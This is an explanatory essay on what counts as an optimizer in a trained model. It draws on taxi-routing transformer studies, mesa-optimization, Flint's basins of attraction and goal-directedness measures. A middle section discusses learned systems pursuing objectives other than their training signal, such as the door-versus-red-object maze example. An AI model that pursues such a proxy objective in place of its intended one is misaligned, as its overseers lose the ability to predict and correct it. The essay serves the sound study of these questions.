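# What Counts as an Optimizer in a Learned System, and Whether General Ability Produces Compact Internal Representations

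## The two questions and the ideas they need

Optimization means finding, among many candidates, one that scores well by some rule. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a model, usually an artificial neural network, until the model performs well on a large collection of examples. Few people would deny that this procedure is an optimizer, but it is much less clear whether the finished model is one too, partly because the word has no agreed meaning. *Defining optimization*, a web page on open problems in agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems), says that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it".

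A second dispute is about how general ability affects a model's internal structure. A model that handles many situations may reuse a small amount of machinery, such as a map and a way of reading it, or it may rely on a huge number of special rules. The two disputes are connected because a search procedure is an obvious candidate for machinery that is short to describe and useful in nearly every situation.

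### A network trained on Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained neural networks on taxi routes. They represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and turned each route into a sequence of symbols: the origin, the destination, the compass direction of each move, and an end marker. They trained the networks only to predict the next symbol. One network, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, was trained on 91 million random walks, which wander through the city instead of taking a short route.

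The network's next move was almost always legal. But when Vafa and colleagues rebuilt a street map from the routes it produced, the map contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map. They also show that high next-move scores are weak evidence of such recovery. In a variant of Connect Four with a board a thousand rows high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

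Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the same network and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. It raises the scores of moves that lead that way. They attribute the bad maps to errors in tracking position, which occur because the internal signals for different intersections overlap and the wrong one sometimes dominates on long, unfamiliar routes.

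Is this network optimizing anything, such as arrival at the destination? And did learning to navigate the whole city make its internal representation simpler than a set of memorised routes?

### What training selects

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with every input. The taxi network has 48 layers of such steps, and at each position in a route it passes a list of 1,600 activations from one layer to the next.

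Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. For a single move, the loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the move that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 6.6 bits. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average loss, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times.

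*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training procedure the base optimizer. The system it produces, here the network with its weights fixed, is the learned model. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. The taxi network shows how much these can differ. Its loss has no term for reaching a destination. Gradient descent selected weights for predicting the next symbol, and a goal compass helped with that because the walks in the data end at the listed destination. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

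Training data can also leave it unclear what a system will learn to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze in which the training procedure scores a system for reaching doors, and every door is red. A system that heads for doors and a system that heads for red things earn identical scores, so the scores give no reason to expect training to produce one rather than the other. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first system would head for the doors and the second for the furniture.

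*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward for actions replaces a list of right answers. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it, such as picking up the trash. Turner notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimize for it. He limits his essay to one family of training methods, and not everybody accepts it even there. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the essayist gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. That disagreement is about what particular algorithms produce. I think both sides can accept the narrower claim that selecting for something does not by itself establish that the resulting system pursues it.

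### Three families of definition

Under the outcome definition, a system optimizes if it reliably brings about a small set of outcomes from many starting points, regardless of how it does so.

Hubinger and colleagues adopt the internal-search definition, under which a system is an optimizer if it searches among candidates, such as plans, moves or answers, using an objective represented inside it. An objective is the rule that scores candidates as better or worse. A learned model that meets this definition is a mesa-optimizer.

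Under the goal-description definition, a system optimizes to the degree that describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. That degree depends on which other descriptions are considered.

The taxi network is somewhat hard to judge by any of them. Beckmann and colleagues tested it on trips with a median of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. It reached the destination on 81% of these trips, and it is unclear whether that counts as reliable. We can predict where the network ends up by assuming it is heading for its destination, and we can predict its meandering route by assuming it imitates random walks. At each step, the compass raises the scores of some of the eight possible moves, and it is not obvious whether choosing the best of eight counts as search.

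### Description length

Claims that a model is "simple" usually rely on description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a fixed language. A million sevens in a row have a short description, because the one-line program "print 7 a million times" produces them. A million digits from a fair ten-sided die take about 3.3 million bits to write down, and almost certainly no much shorter program produces them, because there are far fewer short programs than possible strings. Fewer than one in half a million of such strings has a program that saves more than twenty bits.

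An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for very large objects, but it could determine the result of a comparison involving a small piece of a network.

No program can compute the complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. Running every program in order of size until one prints the target fails because some programs run forever, and no general test can identify those in advance. No other method can work either, because if a program could compute the complexity of any string, a slightly longer program could use it to search for a string with complexity far above its own length, and print it. The string would then have a description shorter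 than its shortest description, which is a contradiction. In practice, any successful compression gives an upper limit on complexity, but we usually cannot prove that nothing shorter exists, so claims that training found "the simplest" solution call for caution.

Prediction and compression are closely related. The loss above, −log₂ p, is also the number of bits needed to record the true move for someone who has the network's probabilities. The full description length is the bits for the predictor plus the bits for the data given the predictor, and the training loss covers only the data. A table of all 91 million routes would bring the training loss very low but would itself be gigantic. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) holds that a system that minimises the training loss thereby achieves the minimum description length of its predictive model, but this leaves out the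 bits for the predictor.

### Senses of "compact" and "general"

People call a model compact when it is short to describe, when it has few effective parameters (weights, or combinations of weights, that its performance depends on), or when its activations are low-dimensional, meaning they vary along few independent directions.

A network with a vast number of weights can still have a short description. The taxi network's 1.5 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take 24 billion bits. A plain list of Manhattan's streets takes about 286,000 bits, at 29 bits per entry for two intersections and one of eight directions. The random walks used in training come from this map, so a program containing the map, the training code and the random seed could in principle regenerate the walks, rerun the training and print every weight, provided the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. This would be true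 even if the network's internal mechanisms were completely disorganized. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long such a program takes to run, so arguments that learned systems end up with tidy mechanisms because they are short need a more restricted description language or a limit on computation.

Effective parameters come closer to what people have in mind. One measure, the local learning coefficient, roughly reflects how tightly the loss constrains the weights. It is low if many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that applied it to the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text) of a small language model. Heads with high values tended to memorise more common word sequences, while those with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as matching brackets. The result is suggestive, but the calculation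 takes a lot of computation and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

Low-dimensional activations can also mislead. In the random-walk taxi network, 244 of the 1,600 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among the intersection signals. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on slightly perturbed shortest paths, and it needs 251 dimensions to hold the same share. The two are about equally compact by this measure, but the perturbed-path network has a far worse map. Beckmann and colleagues could read off only 17.1% of its intersections, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk network by the same standard. Varied routes seem to have produced a better map but not a noticeably more compact one. The random-walk network also had nearly three times as much training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

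"General" can mean competence on unseen inputs or competence across many goals or tasks. Yetman's example of a look-up table is a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12. Adding tables for addition and subtraction lets the device handle three tasks, but it still has no answer for 13. The reverse case is a taxi-routing network that Vafa and colleagues trained on exact shortest paths. For origin-destination pairs absent from its training, 97% of its routes were the true shortest path. But when the experimenters forced it to reroute by replacing a tenth of its moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes stayed valid.

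The boundary between these meanings is not sharp. A taxi network receives its destination as part of the input, so a new destination is a new input and can also be seen as a new goal. Meta-learning, which trains a system across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, makes the boundary even less clear.

### Recoverable information and stored parts

A one-line program that squares its input returns 49 when given 7, though no part of the program stores 49. A printed table of squares stores 49 in a particular cell, which could be cut out. Both give the same answer for 7, so we can't tell from that answer whether 49 was stored or computed.

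For neural networks the usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be recovered from the activations. Barez and colleagues stress that little else follows, because later layers may never use the information and a flexible enough probe may be computing the answer itself. Yetman uses a paper map of Toronto to show that information can be present but unused. The map carries information about the ink available at the printing works as well as about the streets, but its owner uses only the information about the streets to get around.

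To find out whether a network uses something, researchers have to change it and see how the network's behavior changes. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the signal for the taxi's current intersection and added the signal for a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the move that would be right from the new position. It did so in none of the scenes without the edit, and in 8% when they used signals for random intersections. They could also predict latitude and longitude very accurately from the intersection signals, but they say they have not shown that the network uses those coordinates.

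Information that a network has been shown to use may not be stored in a separate part of it. The taxi network's intersection signals share one crowded set of dimensions, and the network tracks its position by drawing on activations from several earlier points in the route. Beckmann and colleagues read the intersection signals best at layer 18 but edited them most effectively at layer 11. They suggest that researchers stop looking for a single, self-contained world model (a representation that predicts how the environment changes after each action) at one layer. Goals raise the same difficulty, because an objective "represented inside" a system could mean a separable part of it, or only something that researchers can find and change through interventions. The internal-search definition counts fewer systems as optimizers if the objective must be separable.

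## Bottle caps, thermostats, trees and a program that finds a square root

Simple objects are a good test for definitions of optimization that classify a system from outside, either by what it brings about or by how well a goal predicts its behavior. A bottle cap has no weights or activations, and we understand how it works, so if a definition classifies one strangely, ignorance of the mechanism can't be the reason.

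### How small a target

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a number for how much optimization has gone into an outcome. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a way of measuring how many there are, which for a finite set can be plain counting. The optimization power is then

power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

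Reaching the best of 1,024 outcomes is worth 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Reaching the 32nd best is worth 5 bits. An outcome halfway down the ranking is worth 1 bit, and a random choice would do at least that well half the time.

The number of bits measures how unlikely a result at least this good would be by chance, so it depends on which probability distribution we use for chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by including a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what happens if nobody acts. A ball at the bottom of a valley has many bits if the default treats every position in the valley as equally likely, but almost none if the default reflects where balls in valleys usually end up.

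The number of bits doesn't depend on the method. A program that draws 1,024 options at random and keeps the best will typically get between 10 and 11 bits, and a program that calculates a good option in one step might get the same. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a measure of optimization should include the number of trials. Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate and more complicated question, because the answer depends on whose effort we count. The people who programmed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, only had to do their work once, while the machine had to work through every game separately.

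He also holds that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer. But one reader pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was none, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### A cap and a liver

*Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or doing something random. A bottle cap easily meets this standard, because without it the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill.

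The number of bits can be enormous. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules. If we treat each one as equally likely to be anywhere in a room of 32,768 litres, having them all in a one-litre bottle counts for 15 bits per molecule, or about 5 × 10²⁶ bits in total. A chess program that finds the single best of 32 legal moves on each of 40 turns scores 200 bits.

Filan explains that the bottle cap is a rigid object and that its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues agree that it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. But Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can also exclude the bottle cap, because he calls something an optimizer only if no simpler description works as well, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler than anything about goals. Filan is uncomfortable with this answer because a system that optimizes badly, in complicated ways that anyone could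 predict from its source code, should surely still count as an optimizer.

His other example is his own liver. It seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance, and better to say that it detoxifies the blood and makes proteins and digestive chemicals. Yet the liver is too complicated for a short mechanical description, and without it he would be dead and have no income. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer.

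One reader suggested the weaker claim that such an object is downstream of an optimizer for some objective if the objective reaches much higher values because the object exists. The reply was that this would make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader thought "health optimizer" was a better label for the liver, because the liver affects income through its effect on health. That sounds right, but without a rule for how far back to trace the effects, every object becomes an optimizer of exactly its own physical effects.

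Comparing what happens with and without a system can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. For example, if a thermostat has a spare that takes over when it is removed, removing it doesn't change the temperature, even though the first one was controlling the temperature until then.

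### A program that recovers from interference

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way. A configuration is the complete state of the system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. This definition requires no comparison with a world that lacks the system.

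His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimizes f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.05, every step replaces the estimate x with

x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1.0 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises by 0.2 to 1.2. The next estimates are 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, and the true root is about 1.414.

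Suppose someone pauses the program at 1.393 and overwrites the estimate with 2.0. The slope there is 16, so the next step lowers the estimate by 0.8, to 1.2. From there it goes through 1.334 and 1.393 again. The interference adds a few steps but does not change the answer. Flint notes that this is unusual, because overwriting a variable in the middle of most programs either has no effect, because the program isn't using it, or causes a crash or a wrong answer.

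He describes the basin as every number that the variable can hold, which is too broad. If we overwrite the estimate with −1, it settles at −√2. If we overwrite it with 0, it stays there because the slope is zero. If we overwrite it with 4, the next estimates are −7.2, 64.6 and about −54,000. At this step size, any starting value more than about 3.46 from zero diverges. Flint's own code uses a step of 0.001, which raises that limit to about 22.4.

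This doesn't refute the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge. But finding the edge takes some algebra even for a single variable. If we started a large neural network from a few hundred points and saw it succeed, we would learn very little about where its basin ends.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

A ball in a valley also meets Flint's definition. It ends up at a low point wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone nudges it while it rolls. Flint suggests comparing such systems by their robustness, meaning how many kinds of perturbation they can absorb and how large those perturbations can be. The ball can absorb changes to its position and speed, but it stops rolling if we reshape it into a cube.

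Suppose we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The combined system can get past a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over. It is also fragile in new ways, since a single flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot. Flint sees a continuous range between the ball alone and the ball with a capable robot, so he treats optimization as a matter of degree.

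Duality is how clearly a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily into the robot and the vase. A tree doesn't divide at all, though it is very robust and can grow back towards full size after we cut off a branch or even cut the trunk at its base. The tree's DNA isn't a separate optimizer, because it does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the rest of the tree. Every cell also carries a copy, so damaging a few copies hardly matters. Natural selection isn't the optimizer either, because it explains where the tree came from but doesn't drive this particular tree's growth.

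A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target set and leaves it as good an optimizer as before. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot carry the vase somewhere else, but no change that small will make the ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same edit to the genetic code in every cell.

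A billiard table and a satellite fail the definition for different reasons. A billiard table is chaotic, so if we move one ball while the others are bouncing around, all of them may come to rest in different places. A small push changes a satellite's orbit only slightly, but nothing tends to bring the satellite back to its old orbit.

The bottle cap does not count as an optimizer because its target set and its basin are the same. Water that starts inside the bottle stays inside. Even if we enlarged the basin to include every position in the room, a molecule outside the bottle would have no tendency to go back in.

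Flint declines to say whether the liver in Filan's example is an optimizer. He counts a person trying to make money, together with the economy around them, as an optimizing system, and he thinks asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This seems reasonable for livers, but it is awkward for classifying learned models, because a model is also one part of a larger system. Under Flint's definition, we can say that the taxi network and its street map together tend to reach the destination. We can attribute this to the network only if the two can be cleanly separated, which we would have to establish separately.

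### Objections to the definition

Many optimization problems can be solved without approaching the answer gradually. To minimize (x² − 2)², a program could set the slope to zero, solve 4x(x² − 2) = 0 exactly, and return the positive root. Fitting a line to data by least squares also has an exact formula. A program that uses these methods never improves a rough estimate, but it would be odd to say that it doesn't optimize.

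Flint's defenders reply that the exact solver does have a trajectory in a physical sense. A memory register begins with arbitrary contents and ends up holding the right answer, so the basin is every possible content and the target is one of them. But a program that prints 7 also turns arbitrary contents into one fixed result. If the reply works, nearly every program that produces an output is an optimizing system, and the definition no longer distinguishes solvers from other programs. I think the objection succeeds against the definition as an account of solving optimization problems. The definition does identify systems that can recover when disturbed. The gradient-descent program keeps correcting its estimate for as long as it runs, while the exact solver does nothing if someone changes its answer after it has finished.

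Another complaint is that the definition covers far too much. A metal bar tends towards a uniform temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, and it will do so again if we warm one end. Physicists and mathematicians already use the word "attractor" for a set of states that a system tends towards. A review of *The ground of optimization* argues that the definition adds nothing to this. Even the clause about perturbations is redundant, since a system pushed to another point in the same basin will head for the same target.

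Flint accepts that the two ideas are very close. *Defining optimization* also accepts that attractors are optimizers, but calls them boring and considers agents more interesting. The reviewer describes an agent as something that combines optimization with learning, meaning it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer says, a discussion of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming.

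Adding unused memory can also inflate the basin. Suppose we give the square-root program 1,000 extra bits of memory that it sets to zero at every step. The number of starting configurations is now 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger, but the target set is no bigger. Measured by the ratio of basin to target, the program is now a far better optimizer, even though it never uses the extra memory. Requiring the simplest description of the system's configurations probably helps with this padding, but it brings back the problem that simplicity depends on the language of description.

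Infinite sets cause a related difficulty. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a square-root algorithm may take the set of positive real numbers to a small neighbourhood of the root, and that these two sets contain equally many numbers. We can compare lengths instead, but lengths depend on the scale. The interval from 0 to 2 has length 2 on an ordinary scale and infinite length on a logarithmic one.

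The hardest objection to answer seems to be that somebody has to choose the target set. We could call any system's exact outcome its target. The perturbation test rules this out for billiards, because moving a ball changes the exact resting arrangement. But it doesn't rule out the target "all balls at rest", which a table with friction reaches from any start and after any nudge. Similarly, a satellite in low orbit doesn't tend to return to its orbit, but it does tend to fall to Earth, because the thin upper atmosphere slows it down. Relative to the target "wreckage on the ground", the satellite is an optimizing system and its steering rockets are a perturbation. If we instead count the rockets as part of the system and take the orbit as the target, the drag is the perturbation.

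Allowing only natural targets wouldn't rule out "all balls at rest", which isn't contrived, and what seems natural depends on what an observer is used to. It may be better to apply the outcome definition to a system together with a chosen target and a chosen description of its states. People can then agree about the facts of a case and still disagree about whether the system optimizes, because they have chosen different targets.

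Two smaller problems with Flint's definition are fairly easy to fix. First, strictly speaking, no closed system stays in its target set forever. A sealed room with a tree in it, for example, eventually decays into a uniform gas. Flint suggests supplying power from outside or setting a time limit. Second, some goals, such as making money or travelling as fast as possible, have no end point. Scoring every configuration handles these goals better than a target set does, and it would bring Flint's definition closer to Yudkowsky's ranking.

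### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) suspects that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things, which he calls selection and control. A selection process can construct any candidate, find out how good it is, and try again, and only its final output matters. His standard example is simulated annealing, which repeatedly tries variations on a solution. A control process gets only one history. A heat-seeking missile, for example, senses where its target is and adjusts its fins, but it can't go back and try a different turn.

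Yudkowsky's measure applies better to selection than to control. In selection, the candidates and the scoring rule are given, so we can compare the output with a random candidate. To apply the measure to control, we have to decide what else the missile might have done, and perhaps guess what it was for.

A thermostat is about the simplest controller there is. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warmer. It doesn't compare possible heating schedules, and it would gain little by doing so. The fastest way to warm a cold bath, for example, is to leave the heater on until the water is hot enough. Search is useful when nobody knows a good rule, but the thermostat already has one.

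Real thermostats store the target temperature explicitly. Demski notes that a more complicated device of the same kind might have many sensors and many responses, with no single place that represents the target, and he thinks of plants this way. A guided missile could have a simple model of the world, track its target in that model, and calculate its course from a formula. It would have both an objective and a world model but run no search, so the internal-search definition would exclude it.

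A chess program combines control and selection. It plays one real game in which every move counts, which is a control problem, and it chooses each move by examining many continuations, which is selection. Demski says putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. But he thinks systems start to seem like agents some way before that point, so he doubts that Hubinger and colleagues were obviously right to leave control out.

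Demski's attempts to draw a precise line between selection and control all run into counterexamples. Perfect feedback about each candidate doesn't separate them, because a chess search selects using rough estimates, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor is it enough that one choice doesn't affect the value of later ones. This holds for a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds, which Demski counts as control because every pull costs real money. Selection also doesn't require a separate trial period after which only the final result counts, since evolution has none. He suggests that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

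*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) redraws the distinction by whether the search happens in the world itself or in a model of it. Search in a model seems more powerful and more like what agents do, though both kinds steer parts of the world into a smaller set of states. Some cases are borderline. A controller can follow the rule that minimizes expected cost under some model of its surroundings without containing that model or doing the minimization. An engineer may have used the model to work out the rule in advance and built in only the rule. Training could similarly produce a network that contains only the resulting rule.

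### When a goal is the best description

The goal-description definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett applies the stance even to a thermostat, though he thinks a thermostat's goal is extremely thin because very little about the device is specific to temperature. Connected differently, it could regulate the water level in a tank.

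Yudkowsky turns the stance into a question about message length. Saying what a system wants, and how good it is at getting it, makes a message longer, so it is worth doing only if it shortens the description of what the system does by more than it adds. Suppose a driver makes 100 trips from different parts of Manhattan and always ends up at the same house. On the map of 4,580 intersections, listing the final intersection of each trip takes about 12 bits per trip, or 1,200 in total. Naming it once takes about 12 bits, plus the bits needed to explain what a destination is.

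But a shorter message isn't enough, because some other description might be shorter still. If we already know that a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to come up heads adds nothing. Yudkowsky expects talk of goals to be most useful when we can disturb a system enough to make its individual steps unpredictable, but can still predict where it will end up. The driver meets this condition if road closures force a different route each time.

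*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the comparison with probabilities. It uses Bayes' rule to work out whether observed behaviour is better explained by a collection of "devices", which map inputs to outputs, or a collection of "agents", which act to achieve goals. If the behaviour is 1,024 times more probable under the agents as a group than under the devices, and we considered both equally likely at the start, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the system is an agent. Saving ten bits in the message corresponds to the same odds.

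*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares behaviour with random choice instead. For a single decision, and measured in bits, their quantity is

G = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a | s)] + log₂ n

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system takes, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The term π_β(a | s) is the probability that an idealised chooser would take that action. The chooser picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is how much the action achieves the proposed goal. When β is 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. So G is how much better the best-fitting chooser predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

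Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, G is 1 bit. If it does so 90% of the time, the best-fitting chooser also picks the cheese 90% of the time, and G is about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half of the time, so G is 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, but 1 bit for the goal of being on the left. As with Yudkowsky's coin, the result depends on which goals we are willing to consider.

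Filan has a more basic objection to definitions based on prediction. Anyone who has a program's source code can calculate exactly what it will do, so describing the program in terms of goals never improves the prediction. Under these definitions, even a program that obviously optimizes would not count as an optimizer. Yudkowsky accepts something like this, and thinks that whether a system counts as an optimizer depends partly on who is looking at it. He says a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains like the moving parts of a machine and might never need to think of people as having goals.

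G avoids this problem because having the source code doesn't change how a system compares with random choice. The drawback is that simple devices can score very well. If we treat a thermostat as making a series of separate on-off choices, and it always makes the right one, it scores one bit for each choice.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a test that is harder for a thermostat to pass. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If we rewire a thermostat so that its "on" signal runs an air conditioner, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. An engineer who knew about the new wiring would have designed the thermostat differently, so the engineer and the thermostat together might pass even though the finished thermostat fails. Whether a trained network passes could likewise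 depend on whether we include its training.

This test still concerns behaviour, though in circumstances that may never arise. Filan wanted a definition that people could check by reading an algorithm, because one reason to identify optimizers is to avoid running dangerous ones. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had produced such a definition.

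## A maze solver and the argument that compression favours search

The internal-search definition comes closest to what Filan wanted, because it depends on the algorithm a system runs. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score well on some objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". They argue that training on a difficult task might well produce a model that searches, because a search procedure can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces, and training tends to favour short solutions.

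### Candidates, search and an explicit objective

The elements can be outputs, plans, strategies or policies, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches over settings of the weights, with the loss as its objective. A network could also fit it by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built in a tree search over predicted future states. They think training could produce a similar algorithm in a network that nobody designed to search.

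It is hard to say what counts as a candidate. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers, yet a classifier with 1,000 possible labels computes a score for each and outputs the highest, which looks like choosing the best of 1,000 candidates. Perhaps this doesn't count because the scores are already the classifier's answer, and it never evaluates the labels against anything further. But the paper contains no rule for when computing a score amounts to evaluating a candidate.

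The phrase "explicitly represented" also needs careful interpretation. In a 2021 interview with Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP, Filan described a maze program with a variable called my_utility, which represents having a long path. Another variable, my_maximizer, is supposed to hold a function that maximizes my_utility, but the programmer has put in one that minimizes it by mistake, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of my_utility. A researcher who found a stored score inside a network, but didn't know how the network used it, could therefore get the objective backwards.

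### Mesa-objective and behavioural objective

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective as the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses in its search. A system's behavioural objective is the one it appears to optimize. More precisely, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because we can write a function that scores 1 for whatever the brick does and 0 for anything else. But we learn nothing new about bricks from that function.

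A system can have an interesting behavioural objective without having a mesa-objective. Hubinger's example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guesses that it mostly ran heuristics (rules of thumb) that training had selected because they won games, and that it had no very coherent internal objective.

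The two objectives can also differ in a system that searches badly. Suppose a chess program scores positions by counting its own pieces against its opponent's, but looks only one move ahead. It will capture a defended pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. Someone who watched many of its games would be unlikely to guess that its objective was to stay ahead in pieces.

Filan suggested in the interview that a behavioural definition might be easier to work with, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed that it does, but replied that we can't tell a searching model from a collection of heuristics with the same outputs by its behaviour during training, even though the two might act very differently in new situations. If several mechanisms fit the training data equally well, the result depends on the training procedure's inductive biases, which are its tendencies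 to produce some solutions rather than others. We have to know what an optimizer is like inside to work out whether those biases favour optimizers.

The definition is very difficult to apply. When asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most networks at the time were not. The paper also assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though it notes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

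### A path with 2,000 junctions

To show how compression could favour search, Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a model to output a path through a single long, complicated maze. They give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the path passes 2,000 junctions, each with two ways forward. Recording each choice takes 1 bit, so the whole path takes 2,000 bits unless the turns follow a pattern. A program that finds a path through any maze has a fixed length, say 1,600 bits, or 200 characters at 8 bits each.

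If training selects for short descriptions, it will select the general program, which is 400 bits shorter than the stored list. The model could then solve every maze, although it trained on only one. If the path had 1,000 junctions, the stored list would be shorter, and training would select it instead.

This comparison assumes that the model receives the maze as part of its input. If the search program also had to store the map, it would be longer than a program that stored only the path, because a map includes the dead ends as well. The task also needs some structure that a short program can exploit. Hubinger and colleagues note that a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression, and that tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. They think chess, Go and shogi are better candidates, because a single strategy, tree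 search guided by heuristics, works well across an enormous number of positions.

But a short, general maze solver doesn't have to search. In a maze without loops, a walker who keeps a hand on the right-hand wall will always reach the exit. This rule is shorter than a typical path-finding program, and it is a controller in Demski's sense because the walker never compares two paths. However, a program that follows the same rule on an internal copy of the maze visits the junctions in the same order, and programmers call that depth-first search. The maze argument therefore supports the claim that compression favours a short, general procedure, but leaves open whether that procedure meets the internal-search definition.

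### A budget split between training and running

Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument, which concerns the diversity of the situations that a model faces. They measure optimization in bits, as Yudkowsky does, and suppose that either the base optimizer or the learned model can supply it. Their toy model is

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x]

Here N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. P is the base optimizer's total optimization power in bits, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The learned model contributes x bits in each situation when it runs, and f(x) is the optimization power the base optimizer needs to produce such a model. The best choice, x*, is the value of x that maximizes the bracket, as long as f(x) doesn't exceed P.

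The base optimizer uses the remaining P − f(x) bits to tune the model's behaviour directly. It has to divide these bits among the N situations, because tuning for one is assumed not to help in the others. By contrast, the model can use its full search ability in every situation.

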